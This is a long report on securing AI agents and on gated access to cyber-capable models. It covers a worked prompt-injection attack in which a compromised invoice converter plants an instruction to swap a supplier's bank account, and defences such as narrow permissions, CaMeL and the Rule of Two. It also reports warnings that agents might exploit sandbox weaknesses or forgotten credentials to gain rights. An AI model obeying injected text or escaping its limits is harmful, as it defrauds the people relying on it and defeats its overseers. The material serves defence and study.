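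An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's powers, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs show a trusted agent doing things it had permission to do, which delays discovery.

Suppose the tool converts suppliers' invoices into plain text and passes the text to a model that has access to money. People are unlikely to guard the tool closely, because it has no such access itself.

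### The same attack against a narrower design

The organisation could split the work among three agents, each with its own identity. One reads invoices, one maintains contracts and one prepares payments. Each receives a credential for its current task, and a central policy service, written in ordinary code, checks every action before it happens. The same attack would then go as follows.

1. The attacker takes over the invoice converter. This still works, because limits on the agents do not protect the converter.
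2. The converter inserts an instruction into an invoice, telling the agent to replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. The model in the invoice reader may well follow it, so this works too.
3. The invoice reader asks to change the bank account in the contract file. The attack fails here. For this task the reader may open one invoice and one purchase order, and it may change neither, so the policy service refuses.
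4. The attacker steals the reader's credential and tries it from another machine. It gives no access to contracts and expires when the task ends.
5. The reader passes the false account number to the payment agent. Before any money moves, the policy service compares the account with the supplier register and the sum with the purchase order. The account does not match, so the payment stops.
6. The log shows that the invoice reader tried to change a contract. It never has a reason to do that, so one refusal is enough to raise an alert. David C also recommends watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts to get an attack right.

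The narrow permission is the main protection against this attack. If the procurement agent had kept its broad rights, a check on each action would have let the attack through, because the agent was allowed to change contracts. Short-lived credentials reduce what a thief can do later, but the converter attacks while the credential is still valid. Separate identities block nothing by themselves, but they let the policy service distinguish the reader from the payer, and they make the log useful.

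The attacker could still use the converter to misstate an invoice within the limits of the purchase order, or to copy every invoice that passes through it. Denying the converter any outside connection would deal with the copying. The design also depends on keeping the supplier register out of the invoice reader's reach. Otherwise, a deceived agent could change the record that the policy service checks against.

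The agencies also recommend that an agent prove its identity before every privileged call and be unable to change its own privileges. If it hands authority to another agent, they recommend that the system record the transfer and set an expiry time.

### Acting on someone's behalf

An agent usually works for somebody, and the system has to identify whose authority the agent is using. The fastest arrangement is to give the agent an employee's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity, reports that this has quickly become common. The agent can then do anything the employee can, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them took a given action. Running an agent under the employee's account on a laptop causes the same problem.

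In another arrangement, the agent has its own powerful account and takes instructions from many people. This is a weakness because the agent uses its own permissions no matter who asks, as the update agent did when it cleared the firewall logs.

Delegated authority avoids both problems. The agent has its own identity, and the user lends it a limited part of the user's rights. The authorisation standard OAuth 2.0 can support this. If an employee wants an agent to read her calendar, the steps are roughly these:

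- She signs in to the company's login service and approves that one permission.
- The service issues the agent a token, a digital pass that can specify what it allows, for which service and until when.
- The agent sends the token with each request, and the calendar service checks it before answering.

The user's password never reaches the agent. A careful deployer also requires both the user and the agent to have permission for the action. An administrator could then use the update agent to delete a log, but a clerk could not.

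Delegation does not solve prompt injection by itself, because an agent with valid authority from its user may still open a hostile email. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which an LLM that processes information from someone drops to that person's privileges. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email would lose every tool that its user would not let a stranger use. The rule is safe, but an assistant that reads email all day would have hardly any tools for most of the day.

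Permissions can be based on roles or attributes. A role-based rule attaches permissions to a job, such as "invoice reader". It is easy to audit, but the role may give access to every invoice in the company. An attribute-based rule depends on facts about the request, such as the agent, the user, the record, the time and the origin of the data. It could let the invoice reader open an invoice only if it belongs to the purchase order the agent is working on, but somebody has to keep the attributes accurate. A deployer can combine the two by using the role as an outer limit and attributes for decisions within it.

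### What the standards lack

For agents inside one company, much of the technology already exists. A framework called SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, and OAuth tokens can expire quickly and grant only limited access. An extension called DPoP ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. NIST argues that organisations could adopt these measures today. It considers many of the problems with agents to be decades old, including shared credentials, keys left in configuration files and roles with too many permissions.

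Existing standards do not settle how much an agent should be allowed to do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to set least privilege when an agent's actions may not be "fully predictable" at deployment. A payroll program needs the same files every month, but an agent asked to find out why sales fell may need almost anything. Booth and colleagues also ask what to do when an agent combines several records into an answer that is more sensitive than any of them and that the user may have no right to see.

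When an agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the second should receive fewer rights than the first. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry information about these rights from one agent to the next.

There is even some doubt about what an agent's identity should refer to. Engineers discussed this at a recent San Francisco meeting of the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, they have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. The difference matters in an incident because responders may want to stop one misbehaving copy without stopping the thousand others. Flanagan adds that knowing which software is making a request helps very little in deciding whether to grant it. She also worries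 that if different services could link the same person's agents, those services might learn about a medical condition or a secret job search.

The hardest case is an outside agent, such as a customer's agent that contacts the shop using the customer's password, because the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. Standards bodies have begun work on this, but the project Booth and colleagues propose leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body for identity standards, told NIST that the identity layer agents depend on is "still maturing".

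NIST has three relevant projects, and none offers finished guidance for agents.

- NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry standards and open protocols, and includes research on how agents prove their identity.
- The identity project by Booth and colleagues should eventually produce a practice guide with worked examples. Their paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has released a summary of the comments, but it is still collecting feedback, as the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, shows.
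- The control overlays will cover both single agents and groups of agents. In the January plan, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), the volume on agents comes last of five, and the whole series is due to be final in 2027. The detailed outline on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, covers predictive AI.

A deployer who connects an agent to its systems this year therefore has usable parts but no official design for putting them together.

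### CaMeL

Permissions limit what a deceived agent can do. Some researchers have gone further and designed agents in which hostile text cannot choose the agent's actions, even if the model would obey it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes one such system, called CaMeL. David C credits the paper as one of the first major publications on this approach.

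Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL agent to pay the invoice a supplier sent yesterday, provided it matches the purchase order.

1. A "privileged" model sees the employee's request and the list of tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the sum and account number, compares them with the order and pays.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
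3. When the program needs the sum from the email, it calls a second, "quarantined" model. This model reads the email but has no tools, and it can only fill in the fields that the program asks for.
4. The software labels every value with its source and with who may see it. Anything calculated from the value keeps the label.
5. Before each tool runs, the software checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might require that the account number come from the supplier register. A number taken from the email would then stop the payment or send it to the employee for approval.

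If the email contains an instruction to forward all contracts to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no line that forwards contracts. An earlier design by Willison used two models in this way. But a hostile email could still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number, and the program would then pay the wrong person. CaMeL adds the labels and policies in steps 4 and 5 to prevent this.

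This design guarantees that outside text cannot add a step to the program or send data where the policy forbids. It does not guarantee that the answer is true. An email could still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and the employee might believe it. The guarantee also depends on the user's request being trustworthy and the policies being sound. Some information can still leak indirectly, for example through how many times the program repeats a step.

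Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes each task slower and more expensive. In some of the tasks it failed, the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says. CaMeL cannot do this because it has to write its program before it reads the email. A more capable model may write better programs, but it would still have to write them before reading the email.

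The loss was larger when researchers applied the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every click, but the planner in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) writes a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before it sees the screen. On a standard test, this design kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance. An attacker could not add new actions to the plan, but could still cause harm by changing the screen's contents to push the agent into a legitimate branch that the user did not want.

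### Six patterns for narrower agents

CaMeL needs special software, and many deployers are protecting simpler tasks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six designs. All six follow the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences.

| Pattern | What hostile text can still affect | What the agent can no longer do |
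|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action the model picks, if the user's own message is hostile | Explain or act on what a tool returned |
| Plan, then execute: the model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | The content of a planned call, such as the wording of an email | Change course after reading something |
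| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result | The result for that document | Reason freely across documents |
| Dual LLM: one model has tools, and another reads outside text | The values that the reading model returns | Plan on the basis of what the text contains |
| Code, then execute: the model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The values in the program, unless a policy blocks them | Take a step that the program lacks |
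| Context minimisation: the software deletes the user's message after turning it into a query | The choice of query | Tailor the reply to the user's exact words |

The shop could use an action selector for most complaints. The model would choose whether to show the order status, open a refund claim or pass the case to an employee. Ordinary code would do the rest, and the courier's report would never reach the model. Customers with unusual problems would have to wait for an employee.

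Map-reduce suits the recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate who hides an instruction in a CV could no longer lower other candidates' scores, because a separate model reads each CV. The candidate could still raise their own score, which is what most cheats would want, so the pattern can work as designed without solving the deployer's main problem.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications, from a booking assistant to a software engineering agent, but they do not measure how many tasks each pattern prevents an agent from completing. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend agents built for a particular job. The experiment with screen-operating agents later tested the plan-first approach, and its results support their doubt.

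### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb that a product manager can apply without redesigning anything. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

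The shop's refund agent has all three properties, since it reads customers' messages, opens order records and sends money. The shop could require approval for refunds, or it could split the work so that one session reads the complaint and a fresh session handles the refund. The first session should pass on only an order number and a category chosen from a list, because a free-text summary could contain a hidden instruction.

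The rule is easy to remember, but it guarantees less than CaMeL. It mainly prevents the worst combination, in which an outsider's text causes an agent to read private data and send it elsewhere. Willison objected that two properties can be enough for harm, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without reading any private data. Whether the rule prevents this depends largely on what counts as a sensitive system. Meta presented the rule as a framework and did not measure how many attacks it stops or how many tasks it blocks.

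### What the limits cost

The main objection to this view is that people buy agents to handle work nobody has planned in detail. If deployers must forecast what an agent will do before granting each permission, they may end up with an expensive version of an ordinary program. The headline of Townsend (2026), *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, suggests that chief information security officers (CISOs) are under pressure both to restrict agents and to keep them useful. Townsend describes them as rethinking basic security practice to stop agents with too many privileges from causing unintended harm.

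How much value the limits remove depends on the job. CaMeL lost seven percentage points on routine office tasks, which many companies would accept for an agent that handles payments. Screen-operating agents lost at least 43% of their performance, a loss few buyers would accept. Nearly all British finance firms withhold broad autonomy from their agents, and most have chosen to keep them to routine work. Their choice may be better evidence of what supervisors tolerate than of what is most profitable.

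The six agencies advise organisations to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency until standards mature, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In earlier guidance, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC similarly said that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Companies may find this advice hard to follow if their competitors ignore it.

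Deployers often try to recover the lost value by letting the agent ask a person for extra permissions. NIST warns that frequent requests lead people to click "allow" without reading, so the approval no longer protects anything. Deployers can instead have the user approve a whole plan at the start, or begin with narrow permissions and widen them as the logs show what the agent needs. Gradually widening permissions suits repetitive work, such as handling invoices, but helps much less with a one-off investigation, where the agent may need a file that no earlier task required.

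Tight limits can also fail against a capable agent. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may still exploit a vulnerability or use a forgotten credential to gain more rights in pursuit of its goal. The NCSC warns that agents might find and exploit a weakness in their sandbox, and recommends several layers of isolation with regular checks. The second view therefore depends on the ordinary security work of the first, because narrow permissions protect little if the agent can read a file containing an administrator's password.

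## Third view: give the strongest capabilities only to verified users

Supporters of the third view want the provider to verify a user's identity before giving them the capabilities an attacker would most want. Narrow permissions don't stop a stranger from buying access to the same model as the online shop and using it to look for weaknesses in the shop's website.

### Why the wording of a request is not enough

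Security work and attacks often start with the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to fix the flaws or exploit them.

A filter that reads only the request can't distinguish a hospital's security team looking for flaws in its own systems from a thief looking for the same flaws, so it must either block both or help both. Adding "I own this server" to the prompt doesn't solve this, because anyone can type that. An identity check gives the provider evidence that nobody can produce by rewording a prompt. Someone who has shown a passport also has more to lose from misuse than someone who has given only a new email address.

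Without such checks, the provider has to use the same setting for everyone, and a cautious provider will choose it with the worst users in mind. Anthropic gives this reason for blocking most cyber work in its generally available models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Much of the burden falls on honest security professionals. Verified access lets the provider keep the strict setting as the default and relax it for people who can show a good reason.

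The argument for verification applies only to some requests. Providers can refuse to help steal passwords without checking who is asking, and developers rarely need a special account for a routine code review. Verification matters most for work such as writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, because criminals need the same kind of program that testers use to prove a flaw is real. Even then, proof of identity reveals little about intent, so providers also ask about an applicant's job and planned use.

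### From structured access to differential access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) compared AI developers with laboratories that print DNA to order. The laboratory keeps its printer, screens each order and delivers only the finished sequence. Under structured access, a developer similarly lets people use a model, usually over the internet, without giving them a copy.

Limiting the strongest capabilities to verified users requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. Shevlane points out that use controls can be procedures as well as software features. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnosis tool. Verified access is a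 procedural control, because the model keeps the capability and the provider decides who can use it.

Shevlane thought that publishing only parts of a model would work badly, because users would know either too little to run it or enough to do whatever they like with it. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot without the code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive, but users could find substitute code online. Developers also cannot take back published information. But a developer that runs the model itself can monitor use, limit the number of requests, close accounts and withdraw a capability that proves dangerous.

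Critics object that structured access gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He added that an open release lets people use a model freely but gives them no say in how others use it.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) goes further and proposes to use access to help one side. It defines differential access as shaping access to advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Developers usually consider how criminals might use a capability and seldom work out which defenders could use it safely. But attackers may obtain something similar by theft, by their own research or from open-weight models slightly behind the best. If defenders have nothing comparable, the result is an "offensive overhang", in which organisations become more and more vulnerable. The proposal has three levels:

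- Promote Access is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases them openly and may even pay important defenders to adopt them.
- Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer checks its customers' identities and controls which capabilities each one gets.
- Deny by Default is for the highest risks. A few vetted users get access under continuous monitoring, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do.

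The choice also depends on how safely the defender can use the tool and how many others rely on the defender's security. Small businesses score low on both, so they may get no direct access to a powerful model even though criminals attack them constantly. The proposal would help them mainly through the companies that sell them security products.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, when its most capable model for cyber work was GPT-5.3-Codex. The model refused plainly malicious requests, and classifiers (programs that sort requests by risk) monitored for suspicious activity. OpenAI admitted that these measures could also hinder legitimate security work. Under the pilot, verified users could do more of this work without interruption, and teams that wanted more permissive models could ask for an invitation. According to Willison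 (2026), individuals prove their identity with a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processes.

In April OpenAI added higher access tiers for users willing to prove more about themselves and their work. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, 2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying the users who get the most sensitive capabilities.

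OpenAI said it did not think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria. It has only partly kept that promise. An ID check is objective, but OpenAI now also uses its own judgement to assess an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) demonstrates what each tier unlocked. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for a published flaw and offered safer ways to check for it. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on, but declined to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted the live-system request as well. OpenAI did not intend this first cyber version to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so approved users mainly gained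 fewer refusals.

Some uses stayed forbidden at every level, including stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. OpenAI's contract terms from August limit use to the customer's own staff and require the customer to report suspected misuse immediately. Government users may not use the programme for offensive operations.

OpenAI also wants to see what approved users do. In April it warned that the more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider stores no prompts or answers. Without stored records, investigators have little to examine after an attack.

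The login rules became stricter over the year. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, while organisations could attest that their own login system resisted phishing (OpenAI). Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that from 1 September every individual member would need a hardware-backed passkey or be moved back to standard access. OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October.

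### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic initially gave a much smaller group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it announced on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw allowed an attacker to remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years.

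Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

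OpenAI invited strangers to apply, whereas Anthropic chose organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. By then, the first group had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

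A provider can examine 200 well-known organisations closely, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes one way to reach more of them. Since August, business customers have been able to have the successor model, Mythos 5, scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot prompt the model, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. The arrangement resembles Shevlane's DNA laboratory, which gives customers the product without giving them the machine.

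In October, Anthropic opened Mythos models to applicants through a wider verification programme. The public can now use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. Fable's safeguards block or limit its work in risky areas, while vetted users get Mythos. This has made the two companies' programmes more alike, although OpenAI also reserves some specialised models for its top tier.

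### The rules in December 2026

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has absorbed Project Glasswing, whose members are moving to its top tier.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is meant for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and repairs | The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, keep their standard safeguards |
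| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attack testing, controlled vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Individual access covers one person |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attack testing, exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack testing of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users; Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government |

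Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants also have to show that they do red teaming for a living. A testing firm might provide a recognised accreditation. An in-house team might provide proof of its testers' skills and evidence of its company's security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

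Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. It bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. From 15 December, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect.

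Both companies let customers use this access only for internal security work unless they separately approve another use. On most business accounts, an administrator also has to switch on the extra capabilities for particular staff or projects. This limits model access within the customer's organisation, much as least privilege limits an agent's permissions.

### How many people screening gets wrong

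Verification errors add up. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 50 of them malicious, and screening stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. It would stop 45 malicious applicants and admit five, and it would refuse about 498 of the 9,950 honest applicants.

The share of attackers falls from one in 200 applicants to about one in 1,900 approved users, but the provider refuses about eleven honest people for every attacker it stops. The table changes one assumption at a time.

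| Change to the example | Attackers admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 498 |
| Screening stops 80% of attackers | 10 | 498 |
| Screening stops 99% of attackers | 0.5 on average | 498 |
| Screening refuses 1% of honest applicants | 5 | 100 |
| Screening refuses 10% of honest applicants | 5 | 995 |
| 500 applicants are malicious | 50 | 475 |

In practice, stopping more attackers tends to mean refusing more honest applicants. Suppose the provider demands more documents and now stops 98% of attackers but refuses 15% of honest applicants. Only one attacker gets in, but the provider refuses about 1,493 honest people. For each of the four extra attackers it stops, it refuses roughly 250 more honest people. That may be worthwhile for a model that could help shut down a power grid but not for one that analyses malware, which is a reason to have tiers.

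Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If attempts were independent, three attempts would leave out only about one honest applicant but let in nearly 14 of the 50 attackers. Real attempts are not independent, because an honest person without the right papers will probably fail again for the same reason. Still, a right to reapply helps honest people most when reviewers require better evidence each time, since an attacker can otherwise keep trying.

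Neither company says in its programme's published rules how often it makes such errors. In August, OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It called this its own error and apologised, but did not say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed. At that time it allowed no retries or appeals. Some applicants can now try again, but support staff still cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it (OpenAI).

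Users on OpenAI's forum have reported problems getting and keeping verified access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), an approved user reports losing access on 19 August and then seeing a message that they might be ineligible. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user reports passing the ID check on a new account and getting the same message. These reports are unverified and cannot show how common the problem is.

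### Stolen and borrowed accounts

An attacker can avoid verification by using a verified user's account. Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says a small group in a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly kept using the model, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

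Better screening would not have stopped this group, because its members never applied. In the invented example, the provider approves about 9,460 accounts. If thieves take over one in a thousand, nine more attackers get in, nearly twice as many as the screening missed. Once the identity checks are reasonably good, a provider may gain more from protecting approved accounts than from asking applicants for another document.

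Defenders of verified access can point to the hardware keys, short-lived credentials and limits on user numbers that both companies have been adding. These measures make theft harder, but they do not stop an approved user from lending out a computer or helping a friend. The provider can catch this only by monitoring what people do with the model. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's checks will not prevent all misuse and describes them as an addition to its other safeguards.

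### What the provider learns about its customers

Monitoring reduces users' privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for a model without its filters. Anthropic normally keeps data from the use of a Mythos model for 30 days, and the verification programme by default requires human review of requests that its automated systems flag.

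A security team's requests may describe weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet, so anyone who stole those requests would know where to break in. Customers have some reason to worry about theft, since Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems in October, although Anthropic says they did not reach customer conversations. Contracts or legal duties may also forbid security firms from sharing their clients' data.

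*Asymmetry by Design* suggests that monitoring start with less sensitive information, such as login attempts and the timing of requests, which can reveal a stolen account without anyone reading the prompts. Customers could also encrypt data in ways that still allow some analysis. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the records in storage they control while automated checks run there, but this is not yet generally available. Until then, some customers that already have zero data retention can keep it. *Asymmetry by Design* also warns that competition may push providers to monitor less, because customers prefer privacy.

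### Small teams and poorer countries

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Large companies can meet the conditions more easily. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it needs a business registration at least one year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Two skilled people who started a firm last month would not qualify. OpenAI's August contract also makes most organisations liable, without the usual cap, for third-party claims that arise when someone misuses their approved accounts in breach of its terms. A bank can bear that risk more easily than a five-person firm.

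Access also depends on location. Daybreak is not available in every region, and Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. In June, a US export order cut off even the EU's cybersecurity agency, a well-connected public body, while some early testers kept their access (Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Neither company excludes countries for being poor, but a paid plan, a hardware key and professional certificates take a larger share of applicants' budgets in poorer countries.

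The companies can reply that the lower tiers are open to independent researchers and volunteer maintainers, and that nobody needs verification for everyday secure coding. Anthropic's August plan would also bring results from Mythos to customers through products they already use, and it added $35 million in credits for open-source security. This helps a small hospital that wants a list of repairs more than a local researcher who wants to investigate a problem that no product covers. Anthropic also requires a separate approval for each service that a security firm offers its clients, which slows down the firms that small organisations depend on.

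### Admission does not make a customer ready

An approved customer may still be unable to use the capabilities it receives. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that energy companies often have few AI specialists and run safety-critical systems under heavy regulation. They need time, test facilities and suppliers who understand their equipment. In June, Anthropic named verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws as the new bottleneck in cybersecurity. A utility that has not yet repaired the flaws it knew about last year will gain little from learning about more.

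Both companies offer some help, such as credits and tools that draft repairs. Their entry conditions may also improve security, because an organisation that replaces its old passwords to qualify is better protected even if it never uses the model. But organisations mostly vouch for their own compliance, and the conditions cover logins, devices and networks more than the permissions of the customer's own agents.

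## Fourth view: keep access broad and act against misuse

Supporters of the fourth view would let almost anyone use a model under published rules, watch for breaches and remove the people who commit them. They accept that some users are dangerous, but think a provider learns more from what people do with a model than from the documents they show beforehand.

### The case for judging conduct

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in McQue's NPR article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Malicious users must be a very small minority of them, although nobody has a reliable count. The rarer malicious users are, the more honest people an entry check turns away for each malicious user it stops.

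Suppose a provider has ten million potential users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. A check that wrongly refused 5% of honest applicants would keep out about 500,000 people. Now suppose the provider admits everyone and runs software that flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 900 malicious accounts and about 10,000 honest ones. If human reviewers then banned every flagged malicious user and 1% of the flagged honest users, the provider would ban 900 malicious users and about 100 honest ones.

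These error rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the software flagged 1% of honest accounts, the reviewers would have to read about 100,000 of them. In either case, 100 attackers go unnoticed, and the other 900 have already used the model for a while.

The argument about numbers also applies to defence. Every school, shop and hospital with a computer has something to protect, and a maintainer who repairs a flaw in popular software protects everyone who installs the update. Having more defenders only helps, though, if they repair the flaws they find. Ahi and Valizadeh (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy*, describe how Google's Play Protect, which scans millions of Android apps a day, uses the company's Gemini models to find malware. Valizadeh works at Google. They also reproduce an industry forecast that LLMs would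 help to produce half of all malware detected in 2025.

Users' conduct can also reveal their intent better than their identity does. A request to find flaws in one website may be innocent, but making the same request about 200 unrelated companies and then drafting extortion letters shows criminal intent that a passport check would not have revealed.

A provider that gives suspicious users access can see what they are working on, but it loses that evidence when attackers move to a private model. In 2025 OpenAI linked short posts on X with long articles in Latin American news sites and traced both to one Chinese operation. Its investigator Ben Nimmo said the company could not have made the connection without seeing how the operators used AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

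OpenAI once relied on advance approval much more than it does now. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that developers used to submit their applications for review, and that in February 2021 OpenAI did not permit tools that generated tweets. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval. Two weeks later it dropped registration and announced automated and manual monitoring for violations instead. It has since brought back approval for a few cases, including police work and services that resell direct access to its models.

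### What a usage policy contains

A usage policy is part of the terms a customer accepts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends input to the company's models, including people who reach them through another company's product. It separates bans for all users from extra duties for high-risk uses. OpenAI puts both in one list, as does Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

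| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans design, production and operation | Bans development, procurement and use | Has no separate rule; bans facilitating violence and illegal activity |
| Policing | Bans decisions on whom to investigate, arrest or sentence | Requires its own review and approval | Has no separate rule; bans tracking people without consent |
| Elections | Bans deceiving voters or suppressing turnout | Bans political campaigning as well as interference | Bans misleading claims intended to deceive |
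| Decisions about people | A qualified person must review them | A human must review high-stakes automated actions | A human must supervise automated decisions that harm someone's rights |
| Exceptions | Tailored contracts for some governments; verification programmes | Case by case, for approved partners | Education, documentary, science, art, or a large public benefit |

Some bans are absolute, such as those on child sexual abuse material, while others depend on permission. Anthropic, for example, allows users to look for vulnerabilities in a system only with its owner's authorisation. Google's exceptions are the broadest, since they cover any use whose harms Google judges to be "outweighed by substantial benefits to the public".

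### Extra duties for high-risk uses

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for legal, medical and financial advice, and for decisions about matters such as credit, housing, jobs and public benefits. A person with the right training, and a licence where the law requires one, must review the model's recommendation and have the authority to change it. The deployer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved.

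If a hospital's LLM recommends a different dose of a drug, a clinician must review the recommendation before it reaches the patient. No review is necessary if the LLM only explains a diagnosis that a doctor has already given. Anthropic also waives the review for some decisions that are entirely in a person's favour. An insurer may let the model approve a claim in full where the law allows it, but a qualified person must check an offer to pay half.

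Equipment that could injure someone needs a qualified person who can stop it at any time. A controller that does not depend on the model's output must set limits on speed, temperature or dose. This contract requirement follows the second view's preference for deterministic code.

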